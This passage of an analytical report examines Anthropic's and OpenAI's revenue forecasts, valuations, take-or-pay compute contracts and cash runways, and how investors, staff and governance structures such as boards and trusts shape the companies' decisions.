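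The cost of completing a task has fallen faster than the token price. Anthropic's prospectus puts the cost per task with Opus 5.5 about 40% below that of Opus 5. If the price of a given task fell by 40% every year, Anthropic's customers would have to buy 2.2 times as much work each year as the year before for its revenue to grow by 30% a year. After ten years, they would be buying about 2,300 times as much work as at the start.

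OpenAI has cut prices aggressively on its cheaper models. In July, GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. In one week of August, Luna ranked third by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Opus tokens cost much more, so the ranking understates Anthropic's share of spending. OpenAI also seems to have kept Codex cheap to win users. Albergotti, who isn't a programmer, found in April that he could work much longer on a Codex subscription than on a $20 Claude plan before he had to pay extra.

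Rolfes thinks cheap models are often a bad bargain. In his example, Meta's Muse Spark cost about 13 cents an attempt, compared with 60 cents for Opus 4.8. But if Muse Spark succeeded only 75% of the time, wasted staff time raised its cost per completed task to $5.83, more than twice that of Opus. This conclusion depends on success rates that Rolfes assumed. If Muse Spark succeeded 87.6% of the time, a completed task would cost the same with either model. A cheap model can therefore take customers from the best one without being as good, and it's already the better buy for work where mistakes cost little, such as first drafts.

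Some sellers can also afford to make no profit on AI. Rolfes estimates that it costs $6 to $8 to generate a million tokens with a leading model. Meta charged $4.25 for the same amount, and its advertising business can cover the loss. Google has advertising profits too, and it runs Gemini on its own chips. By the same estimate, Anthropic keeps about 65% of the $20 it charges per million tokens of Opus 5.5's output. According to Sacra's figures, Anthropic spent 57% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, which leaves 43%. But that spending covers more than serving customers, so it can't be used to check Rolfes's estimate.

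A business that switches to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, or builds its own model on one, still pays for computing but pays nothing to Anthropic or OpenAI. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. American hosting companies offer the newer Kimi K3 on servers in the US and promise to keep no customer data, which removes one common objection to Chinese models.

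Anthropic has also begun to compete with its own customers. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Google owns shares in Anthropic, supplies it with computing capacity and sells Claude through its cloud service, where Claude competes with Google's Gemini. Google can therefore make money from Anthropic's growth while limiting how much Anthropic can charge.

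### Whether better models create new demand

Optimists expect demand to grow faster than prices fall, because each improvement makes AI useful for work it couldn't do before. Anthropic's latest accounts support this. Between the second and third quarters, higher usage and other changes added about $6 billion of revenue, ten times what price cuts and discounts subtracted.

In *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, Azhar (2026) regards new models as the key to Anthropic's growth because they bring in most of its revenue. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when a customer replaces Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 for the same job, the new model's revenue rises without increasing the total. Anthropic's net revenue retention is stronger evidence, since customers could hardly have increased their spending ninefold in a year just by switching versions.

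Cheaper work can also create new demand, which estimates based on current wages leave out. In September, about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching biological databases and helped to find a new enzyme system. Nobody would have hired 950 biologists for this. But the agents used only 210 million tokens, which would cost at most $10,500 at the $50 per million that Anthropic charges for the output of its more expensive Fable 5.1. Such projects could benefit science greatly but earn the AI company very little. It would take almost ten million of them a year to bring in $100 billion.

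New uses could therefore raise revenue above the wage-based estimate, but mainly if customers run agents continuously and on a large scale, as they now do in coding. Otherwise, customers get most of the benefit through falling prices.

### Total revenue in 2030 and 2036

The combined estimates assume that wages rise by 4% a year. Without agents, software development would then cost $1.75 trillion in 2030 and $2.2 trillion in 2036. Other office work would cost $23 trillion in 2030 and $30 trillion in 2036. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of the work that agents take over, and the second is the share of the saving that AI companies keep.

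| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development, 2030 | 30%, 20% | 50%, 25% | 70%, 30% |
| Other office work, 2030 | 3%, 10% | 8%, 20% | 15%, 25% |
| Software development, 2036 | 40%, 15% | 70%, 25% | 90%, 30% |
| Other office work, 2036 | 8%, 10% | 20%, 20% | 40%, 25% |

Anthropic and OpenAI together get 60% of the resulting business revenue, and competitors such as Google and the companies that host open-weight models get the rest. The consumer figures are OpenAI's, with the middle subscription price raised to $20. After 2030, these figures grow by 3% a year in the low case, 12% in the middle case and 15% in the high case. Anthropic's individual subscriptions count as business revenue because many subscribers presumably use Claude for work.

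The results are in billions of dollars a year.

| Source | 2030 low | 2030 middle | 2030 high | 2036 low | 2036 middle | 2036 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | 13 | 48 | 94 | 16 | 95 | 217 |
| Advertising and shopping commissions | 7 | 26 | 108 | 8 | 51 | 250 |
| Software development | 63 | 131 | 220 | 79 | 231 | 356 |
| Other office work | 41 | 221 | 518 | 144 | 720 | 1,800 |
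| **Total** | **124** | **426** | **940** | **247** | **1,097** | **2,623** |

To stay on course for their valuations, the two companies together need about $340 billion in revenue in 2030 with Anthropic at its IPO valuation, or $375 billion at its 4 December price. The middle case is above both. By 2036 the companies need $1.65 trillion or $2.1 trillion, and the middle case provides only two-thirds of the first figure and half of the second. The 2030 milestones assume that growth won't slow, so meeting them is little evidence that revenue will be high enough in later years.

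In the low case, business revenue in 2030 is about the same as today. That would be a sharp break from recent growth, but price cuts and disappointed customers could cause it.

Office work other than programming provides about half of total revenue in the middle case in 2030 and two-thirds in 2036, though today it is probably the smaller part of business sales. If the other three sources perform as in the middle case and AI companies keep 20% of the saving, agents would have to take over about 35% of this work by 2036 to justify the IPO valuation, and almost half of it to justify the December price. If the companies keep only 10%, agents would have to take over about 70% of the work to justify the IPO valuation, and nearly all of it to justify the December price.

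Consumer revenue can't make up the difference, because even the high estimates for subscriptions and advertising total $467 billion in 2036, less than a third of the lower requirement.

### The companies' own forecasts

Anthropic's prospectus contains no revenue forecast (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). Rolfes said in the Morningstar interview that the July run rate of $65 billion was a third of what Anthropic had projected for 2028, which puts the projection at about $195 billion. Anthropic will probably take in about $54 billion this year, so to reach that, its revenue would have to almost double in 2027 and again in 2028. If revenue then grew by 30% a year, it would reach $330 billion in 2030.

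CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had told investors to expect more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030, about half of it from businesses. OpenAI may have changed this forecast since. The business half would be about $140 billion, between five and six times what businesses pay OpenAI now. OpenAI's forecast and the extended Anthropic projection add up to about $610 billion, well above the middle estimate but below the high one.

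Companies prepare such forecasts partly to persuade investors, and OpenAI's sales this quarter are already well below its internal target. Independent estimates are slightly lower. In June, Rolfes estimated Anthropic's 2030 revenue at $150 billion to $200 billion in his pessimistic scenario, $250 billion to $350 billion in the base scenario and $400 billion to $500 billion in the optimistic one. Even in the optimistic scenario, he valued the company at no more than $1.65 trillion, far below the valuation implied by the price buyers paid on 4 December.

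### Counting the same budget several times

Forecasts for separate companies can each look reasonable but add up to more than the whole market. Suppose businesses will spend $600 billion on AI models in 2030. One analyst gives Anthropic half of that, another gives OpenAI 40%, a third gives Google 30%, and others give 25% to everyone else. Together, the forecasts come to 145% of the market, or $870 billion. If every share is reduced proportionally to fit the $600 billion, Anthropic's revenue falls from $300 billion to about $207 billion.

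Adding up reported revenue can similarly count the same money twice when one AI company sells through another. If a programmer pays Cursor $100 and Cursor pays Anthropic $60 for the tokens, the two companies report $160 of revenue between them, but the programmer spent only $100. A study of the whole industry should count only what customers spend, or subtract what the companies pay each other.

The combined table avoids both errors by estimating the customers' savings once and then dividing the proceeds. Counting the entire business market once for Anthropic and again for OpenAI would raise the middle total for 2036 from $1.1 trillion to $3.3 trillion and make both valuations look easy to justify, even at Anthropic's December price.

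## Compute contracts and the revenue needed in the next few years

If Anthropic's share price halves, the revenue needed to justify it halves too, but the company's bills for computing capacity stay the same. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computers under multi-year contracts, and Anthropic's largest contracts are take-or-pay, meaning it must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it. Much of the money is due before 2031, while the revenue needed to justify the valuation can arrive as late as 2036.

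### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic has to spend at least $276.2 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If it uses less Google or Amazon capacity than it promised, it pays the difference. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches the terms and doesn't fix the breach. The SpaceX contracts are much looser, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

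Anthropic also leases Google-designed chips through the chip company Broadcom. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, puts those five-year leases at about $161 billion. Each yearly amount below is the contract's value spread evenly over its remaining term, except SpaceX's, which is the yearly rate once all the capacity is running.

| Supplier | Total | Ends | A year |
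|---|---|---|---|
| Google cloud | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | $18 billion |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | $11 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | $7 billion |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161 billion | Five years from delivery | $32 billion |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029, or earlier if cancelled | $37 billion |

Anthropic's actual payments will start lower and rise, because it pays only as suppliers deliver the capacity. If a supplier finishes a data centre a year late, Anthropic's payments for it will also come late.

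### Why the published totals differ

Tully adds up seven contracts to get $630 billion, of which 70%, or about $441 billion, is non-cancellable. The three cloud minimums and the Broadcom leases presumably make up nearly all of that 70%. Kahn gives $475 billion for cloud contracts alone. Adding the $161 billion of chip leases brings his figure to $636 billion, close to Tully's total.

The $518 billion figure comes from an earlier draft of the prospectus and covers six partners over roughly a decade, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic was signing contracts so quickly that a draft's total could easily be $112 billion too low. Using a running list of compute contracts, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) traced $245 billion that Anthropic had signed or amended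 after June.

Totals of $750 billion to $800 billion seem to include a further $125 billion to $150 billion for Google-designed chips due between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic leaves this estimate out of its table of commitments because the amount depends on how many chips arrive and on what terms. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, presumably uses another selection of contracts.

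The largest total, $900.9 billion, is from the amendment of 10 November. About half, $451.2 billion, is for leases that Anthropic had signed but that hadn't begun by the end of September. Some of these can still fall through, for example if a landlord doesn't get permits or financing. Three months earlier, such leases came to $321.4 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

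### Anthropic's minimum revenue each year

The $900.9 billion total is the most useful here because it comes with a rough schedule. About half is due by the end of 2030: $451.6 billion, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Almost all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

Revenue has to cover more than computing. In the first nine months of 2026, computing and infrastructure took 57% of Anthropic's revenue, and about 12% was left as adjusted operating profit. Staff, sales and everything else therefore took about 30%. If C is the yearly contract payment and o is the share of revenue that goes on other costs, the revenue needed to break even is

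R = C ÷ (1 − o)

| Period | Contract payments a year | Revenue needed a year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $71 billion | $101 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $117 billion | $167 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $30 billion | $43 billion |

The last row is a poor guide to Anthropic's costs in the 2030s. Its average is low because the cloud contracts end by 2036, while some power leases run for 20 years. Anthropic will also sign new contracts long before 2036.

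Until 2030, these contracts require more revenue than the IPO valuation does. The valuation requires sales to grow by roughly 30% a year from their third-quarter level, which would bring in about $80 billion in the first period and an average of $144 billion a year in the second. To average $167 billion a year in the second period, Anthropic would have to grow by about 37% a year. To total $101 billion in the first period, sales would have to grow even faster, at a yearly pace of about 60% from October's $81 billion run rate.

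Anthropic could lower the revenue it needs by cancelling the SpaceX contracts. If the schedule counts them in full, cancelling would save about $60 billion between October 2027 and their end in 2029. The average payment in the second period would fall to $98 billion a year, and the required revenue would fall to $140 billion, slightly less than the revenue on the valuation path.

### OpenAI's contracts

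In November 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was now telling investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second covers a shorter period and the first included plans to buy chips from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which are easier to drop than signed contracts.

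AIStockWire now counts $730.4 billion of contracts signed by OpenAI, based on suppliers' filings and company announcements. The documents don't give cancellation terms for $688 billion of that total, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could leave any of those contracts.

No yearly schedule is public either, so the yearly breakdown below is partly guesswork. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that the Oracle contract would run for about five years from 2027. OpenAI's two agreements with Amazon last seven and eight years. The contract lengths for the other suppliers are assumptions.

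| Supplier | Signed | Assumed term | A year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | 5 years | $60 billion |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | 7 years | $36 billion |
| Amazon | $138 billion | 7 and 8 years | $18 billion |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42 billion | 5 years | $8 billion |
| Total | $730 billion | | $122 billion |

Spreading the $600 billion over 2026 to 2030 gives almost the same figure, $120 billion a year. If Microsoft's contract lasts ten years instead of seven, the annual total falls to $111 billion.

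If OpenAI's other costs were 30% of revenue, as Anthropic's are, it would need about $174 billion of revenue a year to cover $122 billion of contract payments and break even. It currently takes in about $50 billion. Even if revenue grows by 31% a year, as OpenAI's valuation requires, it will average about $92 billion from 2027 to 2030, less than the contract payments alone. OpenAI is therefore counting on faster growth, new money from investors or paying later than this table assumes. It told investors to expect more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030, which would cover the payments that year.

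### If revenue falls 25% short

The table shows an average year before 2031, in billions of dollars. Anthropic's plan is its break-even revenue from October 2027, and OpenAI's is the growth path that its valuation requires. The calculation keeps other costs at the planned level when revenue falls short, although in practice the companies would save a little.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
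| Planned revenue | 167 | 92 |
| Contract payments | 117 | 122 |
| Other costs | 50 | 28 |
| Cash used if revenue is on plan | 0 | 58 |
| Revenue 25% short | 125 | 69 |
| Cash used if revenue is 25% short | 42 | 81 |

Anthropic would probably use its cash first. Its June balance and the November share sales total roughly $250 billion before fees, excluding the nearly 24 million IPO shares that Anthropic says existing shareholders sold. That would cover a gap of $42 billion a year for almost six years. OpenAI has about $130 billion, which would last a little over two years if its revenue meets its plan and about 19 months if revenue falls 25% short.

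Either company could also sell new shares. At its IPO valuation, Anthropic could raise $42 billion by selling about 3% of the company. If the shortfall halved its share price, it would have to sell nearly 6%, which is possible but unpleasant for shareholders. OpenAI would need to sell 6.5% every year at its current valuation, and it has struggled this autumn to raise a quarter of that amount. A high valuation makes it easier to raise money this way, but valuations tend to fall when revenue disappoints.

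Some of the money that investors have promised also depends on revenue. Zinner reports that Google has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030, but can delay part of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion in installments of $5 billion, which depend on how much computing capacity arrives. Amazon's terms are more helpful in a bad year, since Anthropic's bills rise with capacity.

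Borrowing is possible but expensive. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic instead of cash for chip rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. After five years, $10 billion of unpaid rent would grow to $15.6 billion at the lower rate and $19 billion at the higher one.

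Suppliers might agree to wait or accept less, because they would get even less if the customer went bankrupt. But many suppliers have debts of their own, and their lenders have no particular reason to wait. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic has borrowed about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

Anthropic could try to resell capacity it doesn't need, if its contracts allow this. The price would depend on why revenue fell short. If customers had moved from Claude to ChatGPT, OpenAI would need more computers and might pay nearly the full price. If businesses had lost interest in AI generally, every AI company would be trying to sell capacity at once. To fill a $42 billion gap at half price, Anthropic would have to resell $84 billion of capacity, which is more than two-thirds of what it was renting that year.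 Cancelling the SpaceX contracts would be far better, since it would save $37 billion a year for the rest of their term.

The companies could also use less computing for research. At Anthropic, research seems to take much more computing than serving customers does. Kahn reports $9.7 billion for research and $2.4 billion for serving customers in the first half of 2026, but these add up to more than the $9 billion that Zinner's account implies for all computing, so the exact split is uncertain. Cutting research would not reduce a take-or-pay bill. The freed machines would bring in money only if Anthropic could sell the capacity or use it to serve waiting customers, and there may be few of those in a year of weak demand. Less research would also mean weaker models later, which is dangerous for a company that earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old.

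### Suppliers that are also investors

AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought a combined $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the IPO, according to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO* (2026). Anthropic's May round had already included $15 billion from large cloud companies, $5 billion of it from Amazon, according to an announcement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. The memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also joined that round.

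Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on that maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, and if investors value it at ten times sales, they may add $100 billion to its market value. These sales are weak evidence that anyone else wants to pay for AI, because the chip maker supplied the money for them, though the AI company may still earn a good return on the chips.

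In a similar deal in February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years.

The $26 billion in supplier investment from the seven companies would cover less than five months of the payments Anthropic must make by September 2027. The rest has to come from customers or other investors, so supplier investment can't hide weak demand for long.

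The larger danger is that bad news at one company spreads to others. Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic, accepts notes as rent, guarantees most of the debt behind some of those chips and has agreed to buy Anthropic's shares. If Anthropic's revenue fell far short of expectations, Broadcom could lose money on all four arrangements at once. Oracle would be exposed to OpenAI even if it owned no OpenAI shares, because the roughly $300 billion of computing contracts that AIStockWire lists for Oracle all come from OpenAI. Investors who doubt OpenAI's growth therefore have a reason to sell Oracle shares, and a supplier whose shares have fallen has less money to invest in AI companies.

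Outsiders can see only part of this network. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found eighteen relationships, of which only four were named by both sides. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the internet infrastructure company Akamai, but its prospectus doesn't name Akamai. Amazon and Anthropic also report values for the same notes that differ by $15.7 billion.

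### Whether the contracts are prudent

Anthropic had good reasons to sign. It usually has to order capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and in 2026 it ordered too little. Demand for its coding and office agents surprised the company, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, and it rushed to find more computers. It rented expensive short-term capacity, and without that cost it would have made an operating profit in the third quarter. The business also brought in more cash than it used in the first half of the year, so it wasn't relying on investors' money to keep running.

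Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that a company loses customers to competitors if it orders too little computing capacity and may be unable to pay if it orders too much. He said Anthropic plans for a weak case near the 10th percentile, so he expects a better outcome about nine times in ten.

Most of the contracts are newer than that statement, but Anthropic could still make its payments through 2030 without revenue growth. If its revenue stayed at $81 billion a year until the end of 2030 and its other costs were 30% of revenue, it would use about $14 billion of cash in the year to September 2027 and about $60 billion a year after that, or roughly $210 billion in all. Its $250 billion would cover this, even if it kept the SpaceX contracts. It would start 2031 with about $40 billion in cash and $449 billion of commitments still to pay.

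But this margin depends on selling shares. Almost half the cash came from the IPO and the private sale alongside it, and Anthropic signed most of the contracts before it knew whether investors would provide the money. At the end of June it had about $132 billion, which would run out in 2029 in the same example.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for these commitments. Its $13.8 billion of contracted revenue is about a fifth of what it owes suppliers by September 2027. Kahn reports that the company has been offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments, which would pass some of the risk on to them.

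Managers would also feel pressure long before the cash ran out, since few boards would let cash fall by $60 billion a year without demanding more sales or lower costs. OpenAI has less time, since it would run out of cash around mid-2028 if its revenue stayed at $50 billion and its contracts followed the assumed schedule.

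## How investors' expectations reach decisions, and how to test for them

Investors can leave managers at Anthropic or OpenAI worse off for disappointing them, even though they can't order either company to release a model. Their expectations reach managers through six main channels, most of which work even at a company whose shareholders have almost no votes.

### Votes and board seats

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. An investor who thinks the company is too cautious can buy 5% of the shares, propose new directors and ask other shareholders to support them. Directors often make concessions before the vote to keep their seats. In private companies, large investors may instead negotiate a board seat or a veto over certain decisions when they invest. The founders of frontier AI companies have mostly blocked this kind of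 influence by keeping the votes for themselves or giving them to people with no shares.

### The next funding round

A company that spends more than it earns has to go back to investors, who check how much it has grown since the last round. Its managers can work out which numbers they will need to show without being told. If they miss those numbers, the company has to sell a larger share of itself to raise the same amount.

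A company whose business brings in cash can still depend on this channel. Anthropic's business brought in cash in the first half of 2026, but the company still raised $110.8 billion through financing, according to Parekh, mainly to pay for future computing.

A few large investors matter most because they invest in round after round. In February 2026 the Japanese technology investor SoftBank agreed to put another $30 billion into OpenAI, which would bring its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). Few other investors could replace funding on that scale.

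### Conditions attached to money: OpenAI's restructuring

Investors can also write their demands into the contract. OpenAI's funding in 2024 and 2025 is the clearest example, because one of the investors published the terms.

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped the profits of investors and staff, with everything above the caps going to the nonprofit. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion and told the investors it would become a more traditional for-profit company within two years, according to Georgetown University's technology policy centre, CSET (2024).

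Accounts differ on the penalty for missing that deadline. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reports that investors could ask for their money back, while the newsletter The Peak, citing the *New York Times*, says the investment would turn into debt. Either way, OpenAI would have owed the investors money. According to ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain*, one of them, Thrive Capital, also had an option to invest another $1 billion at the same valuation if OpenAI reached a revenue goal.

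In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) published a plan to run its business through a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has to balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI said investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" to provide money on the scale it required.

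The size of the next investment depended on the change. On 31 March 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion with its partners, $10 billion of it in April. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the second payment, due in December, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or in some circumstances early 2026. Otherwise it would be $10 billion. The waterfall is the order in which investors, staff and the nonprofit receive profits. Missing the deadline would therefore have reduced the investment by up to $20 billion, more than five times the revenue OpenAI expected for 2024.

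OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, intervened, and OpenAI then agreed to keep the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

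SoftBank's published condition was about dividing profits, and SoftBank paid in full even though the nonprofit still appointed the board. To get this money, OpenAI had to give up the profit caps but evidently didn't have to remove the nonprofit from control. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, lists two main losses for the nonprofit: its right to all profits above the caps, and its right to govern artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). In exchange, the nonprofit got 26% of the company and a right to more shares later. The coalition still considered the outcome much better than the first proposal.

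### Staff paid in shares

A fall in a company's valuation reduces the wealth of the people who build its models and makes it harder to hire more of them. At OpenAI in November 2023, this mattered more than the board's vote. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how the nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman on the 17th and how he returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

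Loyalty to Altman may have motivated the staff as much as money did. An independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, so investors didn't overrule a safety decision. But even though the investors had no votes, the board backed down once most of the staff were ready to quit.

Staff can also push for more caution. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that employees who joined for its safety mission may leave if they think the company isn't living up to its values. But valuable shares that they can't sell yet give them a reason to stay.

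The companies' leaders have very different financial stakes. Sam Altman has no shares in OpenAI and has said that if the price drops after a listing, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). Anthropic's seven founders each own about 240 million shares, worth roughly $30 billion at the 4 December price, though each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has an award of 300 million shares that depends on SpaceX reaching certain market values and building enormous data centres in space, which gives him a direct incentive to raise the company's valuation.

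### Quarterly reporting

Listed US companies publish results every three months, and analysts publish forecasts beforehand. If analysts expect a profit of $1 billion and a company is on course for $960 million, it can meet the forecast by postponing $40 million of research or safety testing until the next quarter, even if nobody there has decided that safety matters less. This works because accounting rules usually treat such spending as an immediate cost, while any benefit comes later and may never be visible in the accounts.

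A company valued on its growth is more likely to have a revenue target than a profit target. It can raise first-quarter revenue by releasing a model in March instead of April, but not by cutting research. In *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, Moadel (2026) expects Anthropic's first earnings report as a listed company to reset investors' expectations. OpenAI has no duty to report earnings, but leaks about its monthly sales have moved other companies' shares.

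### Lawsuits by shareholders

Investors who lose money can sue if the company misled them. This gives a company a reason to disclose its risks, including safety risks, but also a reason to avoid firm promises. If it promises to pause development under certain conditions and doesn't pause when they are met, investors may use the promise as evidence against it.

Shareholders can also sue directors for decisions that harm the company, such as holding back a profitable model. Such a suit would be hard to win, because US courts rarely second-guess honest business decisions. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a public purpose. Shareholders in a listed company of this kind can sue over that balance only if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic that is about 16,000 shares, which an investment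 fund could easily buy.

OpenAI's directors have even more protection if they delay a release for safety reasons. Under an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), directors deciding safety and security matters must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders".

SpaceX's bylaws restrict lawsuits in a different way, by sending most shareholder disputes to arbitration and ruling out class actions and jury trials, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Lawyers expect a court challenge, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*.

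### Who can say no at each company

| Company | Who chooses most directors | What outside shareholders can do | Where the money for AI comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust (four of seven) | Almost nothing while the founders agree | Customers and share sales |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation (all of them) | Remove up to a third of the board a year, with two-thirds of the votes | Customers and private investors |
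| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | Almost nothing | SpaceX's other businesses and share sales |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Its founders, Page and Brin | Lose votes | Mostly advertising profits |

Anthropic's governance structure depends on two special shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds one and uses it to elect four of the seven directors. A company owned by the seven founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the other three directors. Two people familiar with the plan for the founders' share told The Information that it was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*).

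*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes limits on the founders' control. If most of the founders can't agree, the votes of their share follow the split among the public's shares, so outside shareholders would decide the matter. The founders' share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date.

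The trust can replace directors who approve a reckless release, but perhaps only after the release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit rule requiring managers to defer to the board on such decisions. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, and one of the trust's five seats is empty.

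Under OpenAI's more specific rules, the foundation appoints every director of the business, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Normally, though, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

The main weakness is that mostly the same people run both organizations. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the board of the business when the restructuring closed. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is only an observer on the business's board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values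 on the business. The nonprofit's board arguably tried to do so when it dismissed Altman in 2023, but the attempt failed within days.

The foundation also has a large financial stake in OpenAI. At the end of 2025 its shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A 10% fall in the value of its shares, not counting the rights, would cost it about $14 billion, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025. It gets extra shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which takes growth of 16.6% a year. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards speed.

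The foundation could reduce this conflict by selling its 26% stake. The campaigner Catherine Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation would keep control, because its right to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares. Investors might dislike a controlling owner that loses nothing when the share price falls, but such an owner might be safer for the public.

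SpaceX has no comparable body. According to its amended prospectus (*S-1/A*), the shares sold to the public have one vote each, while those held by Musk and a few other insiders have ten and also elect a majority of the board. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026) objected that the insiders' right to elect a majority would last as long as a single such share remained. According to Fortune (2026), only the insiders' class can remove Musk as chief executive, and pension officials calculated before the IPO that he would have 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity. Musk can therefore ignore both investors who want him to hurry and anyone who wants him to slow down.

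Larry Page and Sergey Brin held just over half of Alphabet's shareholder votes at the end of 2024. Alphabet made about $100 billion in net profit that year, so Google DeepMind doesn't have to persuade outside investors to fund each new model. Even so, Google announced plans in 2026 to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Alphabet's profits give it more time and better financing terms than its rivals, but they may no longer cover everything it wants to build.

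### What founder control blocks

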